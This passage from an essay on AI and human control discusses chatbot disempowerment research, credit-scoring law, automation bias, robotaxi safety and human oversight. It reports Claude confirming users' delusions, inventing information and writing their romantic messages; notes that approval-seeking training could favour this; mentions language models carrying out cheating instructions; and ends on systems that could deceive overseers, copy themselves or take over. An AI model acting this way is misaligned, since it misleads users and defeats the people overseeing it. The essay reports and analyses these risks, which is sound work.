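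All these gains are perceived gains. Charmaine attributed her higher pay to emails and meetings that she had prepared with AI. She may be right, but interviews cannot establish whether she would have got the rise anyway. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may boost confidence without bringing new skill or material benefit. Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, paid for the study and employs four of its nine authors. That is a reason for some caution about the positive findings, though the researchers also reported many that are unflattering to the industry.

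### What a million and a half conversations can show

Interviews can show what people think a chatbot has done for them, but transcripts are needed to see what it wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data outsiders rarely see but also means the company was partly studying itself.

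On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person's values are or what they did next. The researchers therefore looked for disempowerment potential, meaning the kind of exchange in which such harm could occur. Another Claude model graded each conversation as having none, or a mild, moderate or severe amount. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

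| Kind of potential | What happens in a severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential.

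The cases clustered in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, the largest category, the rate was under 1%. In some conversations, Claude assured users that they were victims of coordinated surveillance. In others, it called their partners "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

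These figures measure the potential for harm in transcripts, not harm in people's lives. They are also rough. Over 95% of the model's grades reportedly fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" and a "severe" count as agreement. Signs of actual distortion were much less common. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to regret their actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

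Users' ratings of these conversations are relevant to whether they felt in control. In a separate sample of over 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. People who send a message that doesn't sound like them may soon find out from the reply, while people who have taken on a delusion feel that they finally understand what is going on.

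People who rate their chats are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. If the pattern is real, though, a company that trained its models simply to win approval could encourage these exchanges. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of scoring model that developers use in training. They used 360 prompts written to get Claude to take over, and found that favouring the responses the scoring model rated highly neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

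Anthropic stresses that Claude did not pressure people. People asked it "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer. Handing over a decision can itself be an autonomous choice. But Anthropic decides how Claude responds to such requests, and it admits that Claude complied when it could have directed people back to their own judgement.

Angela, one of the interviewees, felt that a chatbot had helped her leave a bad relationship. A transcript of the same conversations might have shown an AI telling a distressed woman what to think of her partner, and the grading model might have marked it as severe. A reader could not tell from the transcript whether the partner was in fact abusive, or from the interview whether she would have reached the same decision alone. Both studies also suggest that people with troubled lives rely most on chatbots. Participants like Angela reported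 the largest gains, but signs of vulnerability in the Claude data were associated with greater disempowerment potential, so the people who feel most empowered may be among those most at risk.

### Feeling free and being free

Feeling free to do something and being free to do it can combine in four ways.

| | Is free to do it | Is not free to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Feels free | A driver ignores her navigation app and takes the road she prefers | An office worker adjusts a thermostat that has no connection to the heating |
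| Does not feel free | A courier accepts every job because he wrongly believes that the app punishes refusals | A driver cannot reach anyone at the company whose software has closed her account |

Asking people how free they are works well when their feeling of control matches the control they have. The courier and the office worker are harder cases, and they need different remedies. Telling the courier how the app works would free him in practice, though the company may be slow to do so because his mistake keeps him working. Telling the office worker that her thermostat does nothing would take away her feeling of control without giving her any real control. As long as she believes it works, she has no reason to complain, so the fault may last for years.

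One person can belong in different boxes for different parts of life. Elsa may be right to feel powerless over the future of AI, whatever she can now do at work. A survey that asked chatbot users whether AI had made them "more empowered" would mix these parts of life together.

### Does a felt gain count if the real one is missing?

The argument that feeling in control matters in its own right draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They hold that people need autonomy, competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (being connected to others), and do not thrive when these needs go unmet. Some researchers in Bennett and colleagues' review conclude that the feeling of control is itself important, and others link autonomy and agency to less stress and better sleep. If they are right, a chatbot that makes an anxious person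 feel capable does her some good by that alone.

A felt gain in control can also become a real one. Sheilagh, a musician at the start of her career, told Beacock's team that her chatbot reminded her of her good qualities. If this encouragement gets her to play in public, she will gain practice and perhaps an audience, even if the chatbot knew little about her talent.

Self-determination theory treats autonomy and competence as separate needs, however, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, argue that AI can support one while undermining the other. A manager who gets ready-made answers from a chatbot may feel more competent while making fewer of her own decisions. The theory gives no reason to think that feeling more competent makes up for the loss of autonomy.

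A sense of control is also useful because it is usually accurate. People rely on it to decide whether to practise, get help or complain, so a false sense of control can keep them from doing so when they need to. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which colonoscopists who had worked with AI for some months found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But a doctor whose skill was getting worse in this way would need to notice, and she might not if she felt as capable as ever. Margondai and colleagues predict that people may eventually come to prefer depending on AI. This is unproven, but if it happened, satisfaction ratings would be highest when people were least able to work without it.

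Feeling in control without being in control is a bigger problem for some kinds of gain than for others. If Angela feels calmer after talking to a chatbot, she is calmer, though she may not have become better at calming herself. A relational gain depends on other people responding as she expects. A structural gain that exists only as a feeling is worth very little, because a clinic or an employer does not treat someone better just because she feels powerful. A slave who feels free because his master is kind is still in his master's power. Feeling powerful may even do Angela harm if it makes her less inclined to join others who want the institution to change.

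Someone might reply that this standard is unfair, because glasses improve a person's sight even though she sees no better without them. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful, but few readers would give up books for that reason. Margondai and colleagues answer that a calculator replaces only arithmetic, whereas AI can replace judgement, which earlier tools left to their users. Sharma and colleagues, however, think that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered, unless she needed that skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values.

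The reply is right that people need not be able to do everything unaided. A fair test would measure what someone can do with the tools she can count on having. Glasses pass easily, since they are cheap and many firms make them. The retinal implants did not, because only one company could repair them. For a chatbot, the test would check whether its user could get by during an outage or after a price rise, and whether she could tell when it was wrong. Travis can check his mental arithmetic in a few seconds, but to find out whether he could still do his data analysis, he would have to do some of it without the chatbot, which would take much longer.

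## Opacity, explanation and human review

People can often check a chatbot's answer elsewhere, but someone refused a loan because of a credit score may have no other source to check the score against. The SCHUFA judgment of the EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023) concerns a German woman, identified as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan.

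OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

### Opaque to whom?

Opacity is a given person's inability to find out why a system produced a given result. A system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. In a case like OQ's, four parties each have a different view:

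| | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The refusal, her score and her own records, if she asks | How much each record counted |
| Bank clerk | The application, the score and the bank's cut-off | How the agency calculated the score |
| Scoring agency | The data, the formula and the weights | Circumstances that never reach its files, such as why she moved house |
| Regulator | Whatever it orders the companies to hand over | Mistakes that nobody reports |

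A regulator that can investigate may decide it doesn't need to. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020 because it had not been established that SCHUFA was breaking the rules.

Opacity also depends on what a person wants to know. The clerk can tell the applicant that her score was below the bank's cut-off, but not how to raise it. The agency can recalculate any score exactly, but it has trouble finding out whether the people banks refused would have repaid, since they never got the loan.

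In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) make a machine's level of autonomy depend partly on how well the people working with it can understand what it does. In lending, however, a score calculated by a fixed formula involves very little autonomy, like the program that prints prime numbers, but is completely opaque to an applicant who is not allowed to see the formula.

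### Secrecy, technical knowledge and complexity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep systems secret, to protect their business or stop people from gaming the results. Most people lack the technical knowledge to read code or a statistical model. Some models that learn from data are too complex for anyone to follow, even an expert with full access. Burrell's example of this last source was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network did not divide the task into steps that would make sense to people.

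Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. A law can overcome secrecy by requiring disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who keeps the details confidential. Plain language, education or a knowledgeable adviser can make up for a lack of technical knowledge. Complexity is harder to deal with, but engineers can use a simpler model or test a complex one by changing its inputs and recording how the results change.

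A remedy for opacity achieves little if it addresses the wrong source. OQ's main obstacle was secrecy, so software that helps engineers interpret neural networks would not have helped her. If SCHUFA had published its formula, she might then have needed a statistician to explain it.

Complexity can also be a choice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for important decisions developers should use models that people can inspect, instead of building a black box and trying to explain it afterwards. In a 2018 competition on home loan data, her team produced an inspectable model that predicted repayment about as well as the black boxes they had tried. Simple models tend to do worse on some kinds of data, such as images and speech, where no single pixel or sound means much. But credit records are mostly tables of meaningful facts, such as missed payments, so a lender that says its model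 has to be incomprehensible ought to show how much accuracy it would lose by using a simpler one.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side of the case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

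SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information. If that were right, someone in OQ's situation could be left without protection. The agency would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the scoring because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people whether or not they object. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

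The ruling partly closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Amsterdam judgment on Uber. After SCHUFA, the credit agency's calculation may already count as a decision, even if a clerk at the bank is involved. This places the duty to explain on the agency, which has the information.

The ruling's scope now depends largely on the word "strongly". The ruling clearly covers the agency if a bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores. But if the bank also looks at applicants' income and savings and refuses only 60, the agency could argue that its score was only one factor. An agency cannot always tell how a bank uses its scores, although it could ask.

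### What the company has to explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

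An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

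The CJEU, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the procedure worked and why it produced its result. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

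The agency also claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The judgment suits the different needs of the people involved. CK needed something she could understand, while a regulator checking whether the explanation was true would need the formula. But a short, clear explanation is also easy to get wrong or to fake, as CK's very good score shows. The judgment requires companies to explain what they "actually applied", but CK would have had difficulty telling whether an explanation met that requirement. Her protection depends on a regulator or court that is willing to examine the file and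 has staff who can understand it.

### Accurate but useless

An explanation can be true and easy to understand and still give a loan applicant nothing to act on. Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 85 points and takes off 12 for being under 30, 6 for each change of address in the past three years, and 4 for each credit card after the second. A bank lends to anyone with at least 60.

An applicant aged 27 has moved twice and has four credit cards, so she loses 12 points for being under 30, 12 for the moves and 8 for the cards. Her score is 53, and the bank refuses her. It explains that her age and recent moves lowered her score the most. This is correct, since they account for 24 of the 32 points she lost, but she cannot change her age or undo the moves.

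A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could tell her, "With two credit cards instead of four, you would have scored 61 and received the loan." This tells her what she might change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can provide them without revealing its whole formula and they work even when a model is too complex to describe.

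To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would alter the result. If *x* stands for her data and *f*(*x*) for her score, the program looks for other data, *x′*, that are as close as possible to *x* but for which *f*(*x′*) is at least 60. The difficulty is deciding what "close" means. If the program only counts how many entries change, three answers are equally good. She would have passed if she had held two fewer cards (61 points), been over 30 (65) or not moved (65). All three statements are true, but she can act only on the first. The developers can fix this by telling the program to treat age and past addresses as unchangeable, but someone has to think of doing so.

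Even the useful answer might mislead the applicant. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that changing one entry in a model rarely corresponds neatly to a single action in someone's life. If she cancels two cards, she may have less money for an emergency, and the agency might change its formula before she applies again. They also observed that when several explanations are available, the company chooses which one people hear. A bank that sells debt consolidation loans might choose an explanation that steers people towards those loans.

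The explanation that is harder to act on could still be more useful to her. If the agency had confused her with a neighbour and she had never moved, she would notice the mistake from the statement about her moves. Correcting it would raise her score to 65, whereas if she followed the advice about credit cards, she would cancel two cards for no good reason. Applicants need to know which facts the agency relied on if they want to contest a decision, and what they could change if they want to do better next time. A good refusal letter would explain both, which would take about three sentences in this example.

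### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amendment would have listed the cases in which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then have argued more easily that it needed to refuse loans automatically, even though it employed clerks who could assess the applications. In *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, the law firm Steptoe said the plans would significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decisions.

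Member states appear to have resisted. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league LDH, a coalition that includes LDH was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. The existing Article 22 applies for now.

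### When a reviewer makes a difference

The usual remedy for a doubtful automated decision is to have a person review it, such as a clerk who approves each refusal. How often the clerk agrees with the software is a poor measure of how well the clerk catches its mistakes. Suppose the software recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. A perfect reviewer would overturn those 50 refusals and so agree with the software 95% of the time. A reviewer who overturned 50 refusals at random would have the same rate of agreement but would correct only two or three mistakes on average.

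Theresa Züger, Philipp Mahlow and colleagues examined what makes the difference in *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of the factors that influence human reviewers in consumer lending. It belongs to a larger project that also covers content moderation and aviation, which HIIG's *Human in the Loop?* describes. The researchers look at both the general conditions in which a lender operates and the way its staff and software work together:

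- the lender's economic aims and its appetite for risk
- how the reviewers understand their role
- the technical design of the system
- how much power the reviewers have, since some can reassess the whole case, some can only make changes, and some must follow a fixed list of criteria

Wolfgang Schulz, who directs the institute's research on the project, adds the reviewers' qualifications and the rules on liability.

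Together, these factors can make a reviewer useless even if nobody intended it. A clerk who approves a loan against the software's advice may have to explain herself if the customer defaults. If she wrongly confirms a refusal, nobody is likely to find out, because the customer never gets the chance to repay. Her safest course is therefore to agree with every refusal. More training won't change this, but the bank could recheck a random sample of refusals, or lend to a few borderline applicants to see how many repay.

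### Automation bias

People also tend to trust automated advice when they have good reason to doubt it, and to overlook problems that a machine hasn't flagged. Researchers call this automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they did so about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

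*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) studied professionals rather than students. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
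| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are for good and bad advice only, so we can't tell from them how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. Wrong suggestions are also rarer in practice than in this experiment, and a system that is usually right could improve results overall while making its mistakes harder to catch.

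In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people recruited online predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. Seeing an algorithm's estimate improved their predictions, but on average they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also judged the algorithm's accuracy poorly, so they could not tell when to overrule it.

Reviewers sometimes do much better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A software fault had made the county's risk tool show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

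The call workers could compare the score with what they had heard from the caller and with the family's records. The online participants had only a few facts about each borrower, all of which the algorithm had already used. A bank clerk could be in either position. If she sees only the score and the form it was based on, she has no independent grounds for disagreeing. But she may be able to ring the applicant and learn that the missed payments happened during a stay in hospital, which is information the software didn't have.

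People may also rely too much on advice in general rather than on machines in particular. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. A reviewer the bank hired to catch biased scores may therefore let one through because it confirms her own prejudice.

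### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch and correct errors, though the evidence suggests people cannot do this reliably. He thinks such rules can even do harm. They give officials and the public false confidence in flawed systems, and they let agencies and software companies blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

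Green proposes shifting the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review the justification. Private lenders have no obvious equivalent, though a financial regulator could ask a bank for the same evidence.

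Later writers mostly accept his evidence but think that oversight can be improved. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over her own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. The bank clerk who sees only a score lacks the relevant information, and the clerk who is afraid to approve loans lacks suitable intentions.

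Johann Laux (2023) suggests that institutions should distrust human overseers as they distrust other people with power, for instance by requiring them to give reasons, limiting their terms and having them decide in groups. He also separates two jobs that are often both called "human oversight". In the first, there is no decision until the person acts, as when a clerk has to sign every refusal. In the second, the person corrects a decision already made, as when a specialist hears an appeal.

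Green's argument is strongest against the clerk who signs every refusal, because she sees hundreds of cases, most of them decided correctly, and will find it hard to stay alert. It is weaker against appeals, in which the applicant has pointed to a particular mistake and brought new information. Testing an algorithm before a bank adopts it cannot replace appeals, since no test would reveal that the agency has mixed up one applicant with her neighbour. But appeals only help people who know they can appeal and have some idea what went wrong, so applicants need a usable explanation.

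### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its results correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, known as automation bias. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

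This is more than many older rules required, and it meets several of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues list. But Laux complains that the act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. Awareness of a bias may not be enough to prevent it, since the writers' opinions shifted even after they were warned that their AI assistant was slanted. A bank could write a good manual, train its clerks and still have reviewers who catch almost nothing. To find out, it would have to slip known mistakes into their work and count how many they correct, as airport security managers do with fake weapons in luggage.

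According to Steptoe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The European Parliament approved a set of changes to the act on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

Borrowers get a right to human review sooner. Member states had to apply the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the directive entitles the applicant to a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the decision by a person at the lender. A clerk who has only the score cannot provide that explanation, so the bank will need more information from the agency.

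## Why comparing humans and machines in the abstract does not settle the worries

People often defend automated decisions by pointing out that a clerk who turns down a borrower on a hunch may give no better explanation than a computer. They also answer worries about autonomous systems by saying that machines have no free will, or that they make fewer mistakes than people. Bächle thinks these comparisons distract attention from how the systems change people's relations with the world and with each other. But all three comparisons contain a good deal of truth, and each answers some worries.

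### Machines have no free will

According to Johnson and Verdicchio, people who hear that a machine is autonomous tend to imagine something with free will and interests of its own that programming could not control. If machines have no free will, this fear is a category mistake.

Gransche's test, whether a being could decide to make an exception to a rule it accepts, gives a strong reason to think machines have no autonomy. In his view, even a person who follows rules as routinely as a machine is continually refraining from making an exception, while a robot isn't refraining from anything. People also judge what counts as an option. A driver at a junction could hold her breath or sit down in the road, but she doesn't consider either because they have nothing to do with what she wants. A route planner, by contrast, compares routes by criteria that somebody gave it.

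If this is right, a robotaxi that enters a closed lane is not rebelling, and punishing it would achieve nothing. But a machine can hurt people without rebelling. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and 189 people died. People who worry about such software want to know whether the pilots can overrule it, which depends on the controls, their training and what the manufacturer has told them.

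A machine's lack of free will can even make matters worse. An official may refuse her boss's order to stop a sick man's benefits, and her boss knows this. Developers can train a program to refuse some instructions, but they decide which ones. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out instructions to cheat far more often than people did.

### Human minds are opaque too

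In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use AI systems that could substantially affect someone's life unless they could fully explain their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody holds people to this standard. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then cite her credit history as the reason. Judges give reasons for their rulings, but nobody can inspect how a judge decided that a witness was honest, and higher courts are reluctant to overturn such findings.

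Zerilli and colleagues support a right to the kind of explanation people give each other, such as which factors counted most, instead of an account of the machine's inner workings. They think the level of transparency required should depend on the stakes of the decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes it. They would allow a stricter standard for machines that could be far more accurate and less biased than people.

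According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues suggest that people are stricter with machines because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, using the Boeing crash as an example. "The software believed the plane was climbing" is the kind of explanation people give each other. It is accurate, but it omits the most useful fact, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can find and correct such a flaw, but nobody can redesign a clerk's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people are more responsible for what they can redesign and should therefore hold it to a higher standard, unless this would block a system whose benefits outweigh the loss of transparency.

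They add that some neural networks have no reasons that anyone could put into words. They imagine one with 1,200 inputs, each the colour of a pixel, that decides whether a picture contains a dog partly by calculating *x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Another program could give a readable approximation, but nobody could check whether it matched what the network was doing. Günther and Kasirzadeh would explain such a network by its design, though that would help an engineer more than a person the network had misidentified. Their argument from responsibility is stronger because it also applies to simple programs.

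Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same in everyone and change slowly, so others know roughly what to expect, whereas AI systems differ widely in their data and goals and change fast. A bank knows that some clerks favour applicants with certain accents, but a model may penalise people for something nobody has thought to check. Hill would be equally wary of a new kind of human who varied as much as AI systems do.

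Human reasoning is opaque too, so replacing software with a person is no remedy by itself, but this comparison leaves open what anyone can do about a hidden mistake. Muralidharan and Savulescu observe that people value transparency because it serves other goals, such as contesting a decision or planning around it. Societies tolerate opaque reasoning in judges partly because hearings are usually public and the losing side may be able to appeal. Zerilli and colleagues are right that appeals are narrowly limited, but a limited right of appeal is better than none. A bank that defends its opaque software by comparing it to judges should also offer its customers something like an appeal.

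### Machines make fewer mistakes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that, regardless of fault, they were in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes causing death or serious injury, the reduction was 95%.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
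|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human figures come from police records. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit every city, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about three quarters.

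Independent researchers also found a large difference. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo did worse than people only in Austin. This need not contradict the company's good results there, since the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police and its data ended in 2024.

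These results make a strong case for allowing the cars on city streets. Anyone who opposes that because it feels wrong for a machine to be in charge has to explain why hundreds more people should get hurt.

The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers has limits. The human figures exclude freeways, so they are little help in judging whether California was right to close its freeways to the cars. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The size of the improvement also depends on how people drive in each place. Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the human rate is almost three times as high in San Francisco.

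A low average crash rate also leaves other questions open. Waymo's cars were still in about 180 injury crashes, and the people hurt in them may need someone to explain what happened and compensate them. A road worker wants to know whether she can stop a car coming towards her. A single software flaw can affect the whole fleet until the company corrects it, although the correction can also reach every car.

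### The socio-technical argument

The worries that remain are largely about what people can do when something goes wrong. The socio-technical argument starts from them:

1. People who worry about opaque autonomous systems mainly want to know who can intervene, who can contest the results, who answers for harm, and who can leave, meaning stop dealing with the system without great loss.
2. The answers depend on the arrangement of people, devices, rules and organisations around the system.
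3. The same machine can work in two arrangements that give different answers.
4. Facts about humans and machines as such are the same in both arrangements, so they cannot settle these worries.

This works like a controlled experiment. If the answers change while the machine stays the same, the machine alone did not determine them, though it may still have contributed.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. A defendant might find it degrading for a computer to sentence him, even if he could appeal to a human judge. He objects to what the machine is, so no improvement in the arrangement would fully satisfy him. The argument covers practical worries, like those of the Uber drivers who lost their accounts and couldn't get anyone to hear their side, but it does not address this complaint.

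### One program in two councils

Suppose two councils, Ashby and Corley, buy the same version of a program that flags housing benefit claims as possible fraud. In each town it flags 1,000 claims a year and is wrong about 300 of them.

In Ashby, payments stop as soon as the program flags a claimant. She gets a letter that mentions "irregularities". The staff who answer the phone can't see why the program flagged her and can't restart the payments. A contractor reviews the case after eight weeks.

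In Corley, payments continue for three weeks while an officer checks the claim. She can see which records led to the flag, she rings the claimant, and she has the authority to dismiss the flag. If she stops the payments, she signs a letter listing the records she relied on, and the claimant can appeal to a panel.

If a typical claim is £150 a week, Ashby wrongly withholds £1,200 from each of 300 households, and some of them may lose their homes. Corley withholds nothing from those households as long as its officers spot the mistakes. But it has to pay the officers, and it pays the 700 dishonest claimants about £315,000 in total while it checks their claims.

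The program has no free will in either town and is equally opaque in both. If it spots fraud better than an officer working alone, it does so in both. Yet an innocent claimant in Corley can get someone to intervene, contest the result and find out who is responsible, while in Ashby she can do none of this for two months. She can't easily leave in either town, because she needs the benefit to pay her rent, so Corley's other protections matter more.

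If Ashby replaced the program with an inspector who stopped payments on a hunch and explained nothing, claimants would be in almost the same position. The main problem was therefore not that a machine made the decision. Using a machine does affect the scale of the problem, however, because the program could check every claim in the country overnight, which no inspector could do.

### Deployment needs measured comparisons

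A council thinking of buying the program still needs to know how often it is wrong. If 950 of every 1,000 flags were mistaken, no appeals panel would make the program worth having. Regulators likewise could not sensibly decide whether to allow robotaxis without comparing them with human drivers.

These comparisons, though, are concrete. Waymo's figures compare two arrangements in particular cities: cars that the company maintains, limits to certain streets and supports with remote staff, and people driving all sorts of cars, some of them while tired or drunk. A council should likewise use its own claims to test the program together with its officers against the officers alone. The socio-technical argument gives no reason to ignore the results of such a trial, but it does give a reason to distrust anyone who skips the trial because "machines are more accurate than people".

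### A system that could defeat any arrangement

Corley's officer can dismiss a flag because the program cannot stop her. She would be much less secure against a system that could deceive her, copy itself to other computers or turn her colleagues against her.

Paul Christiano warned of systems like this in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

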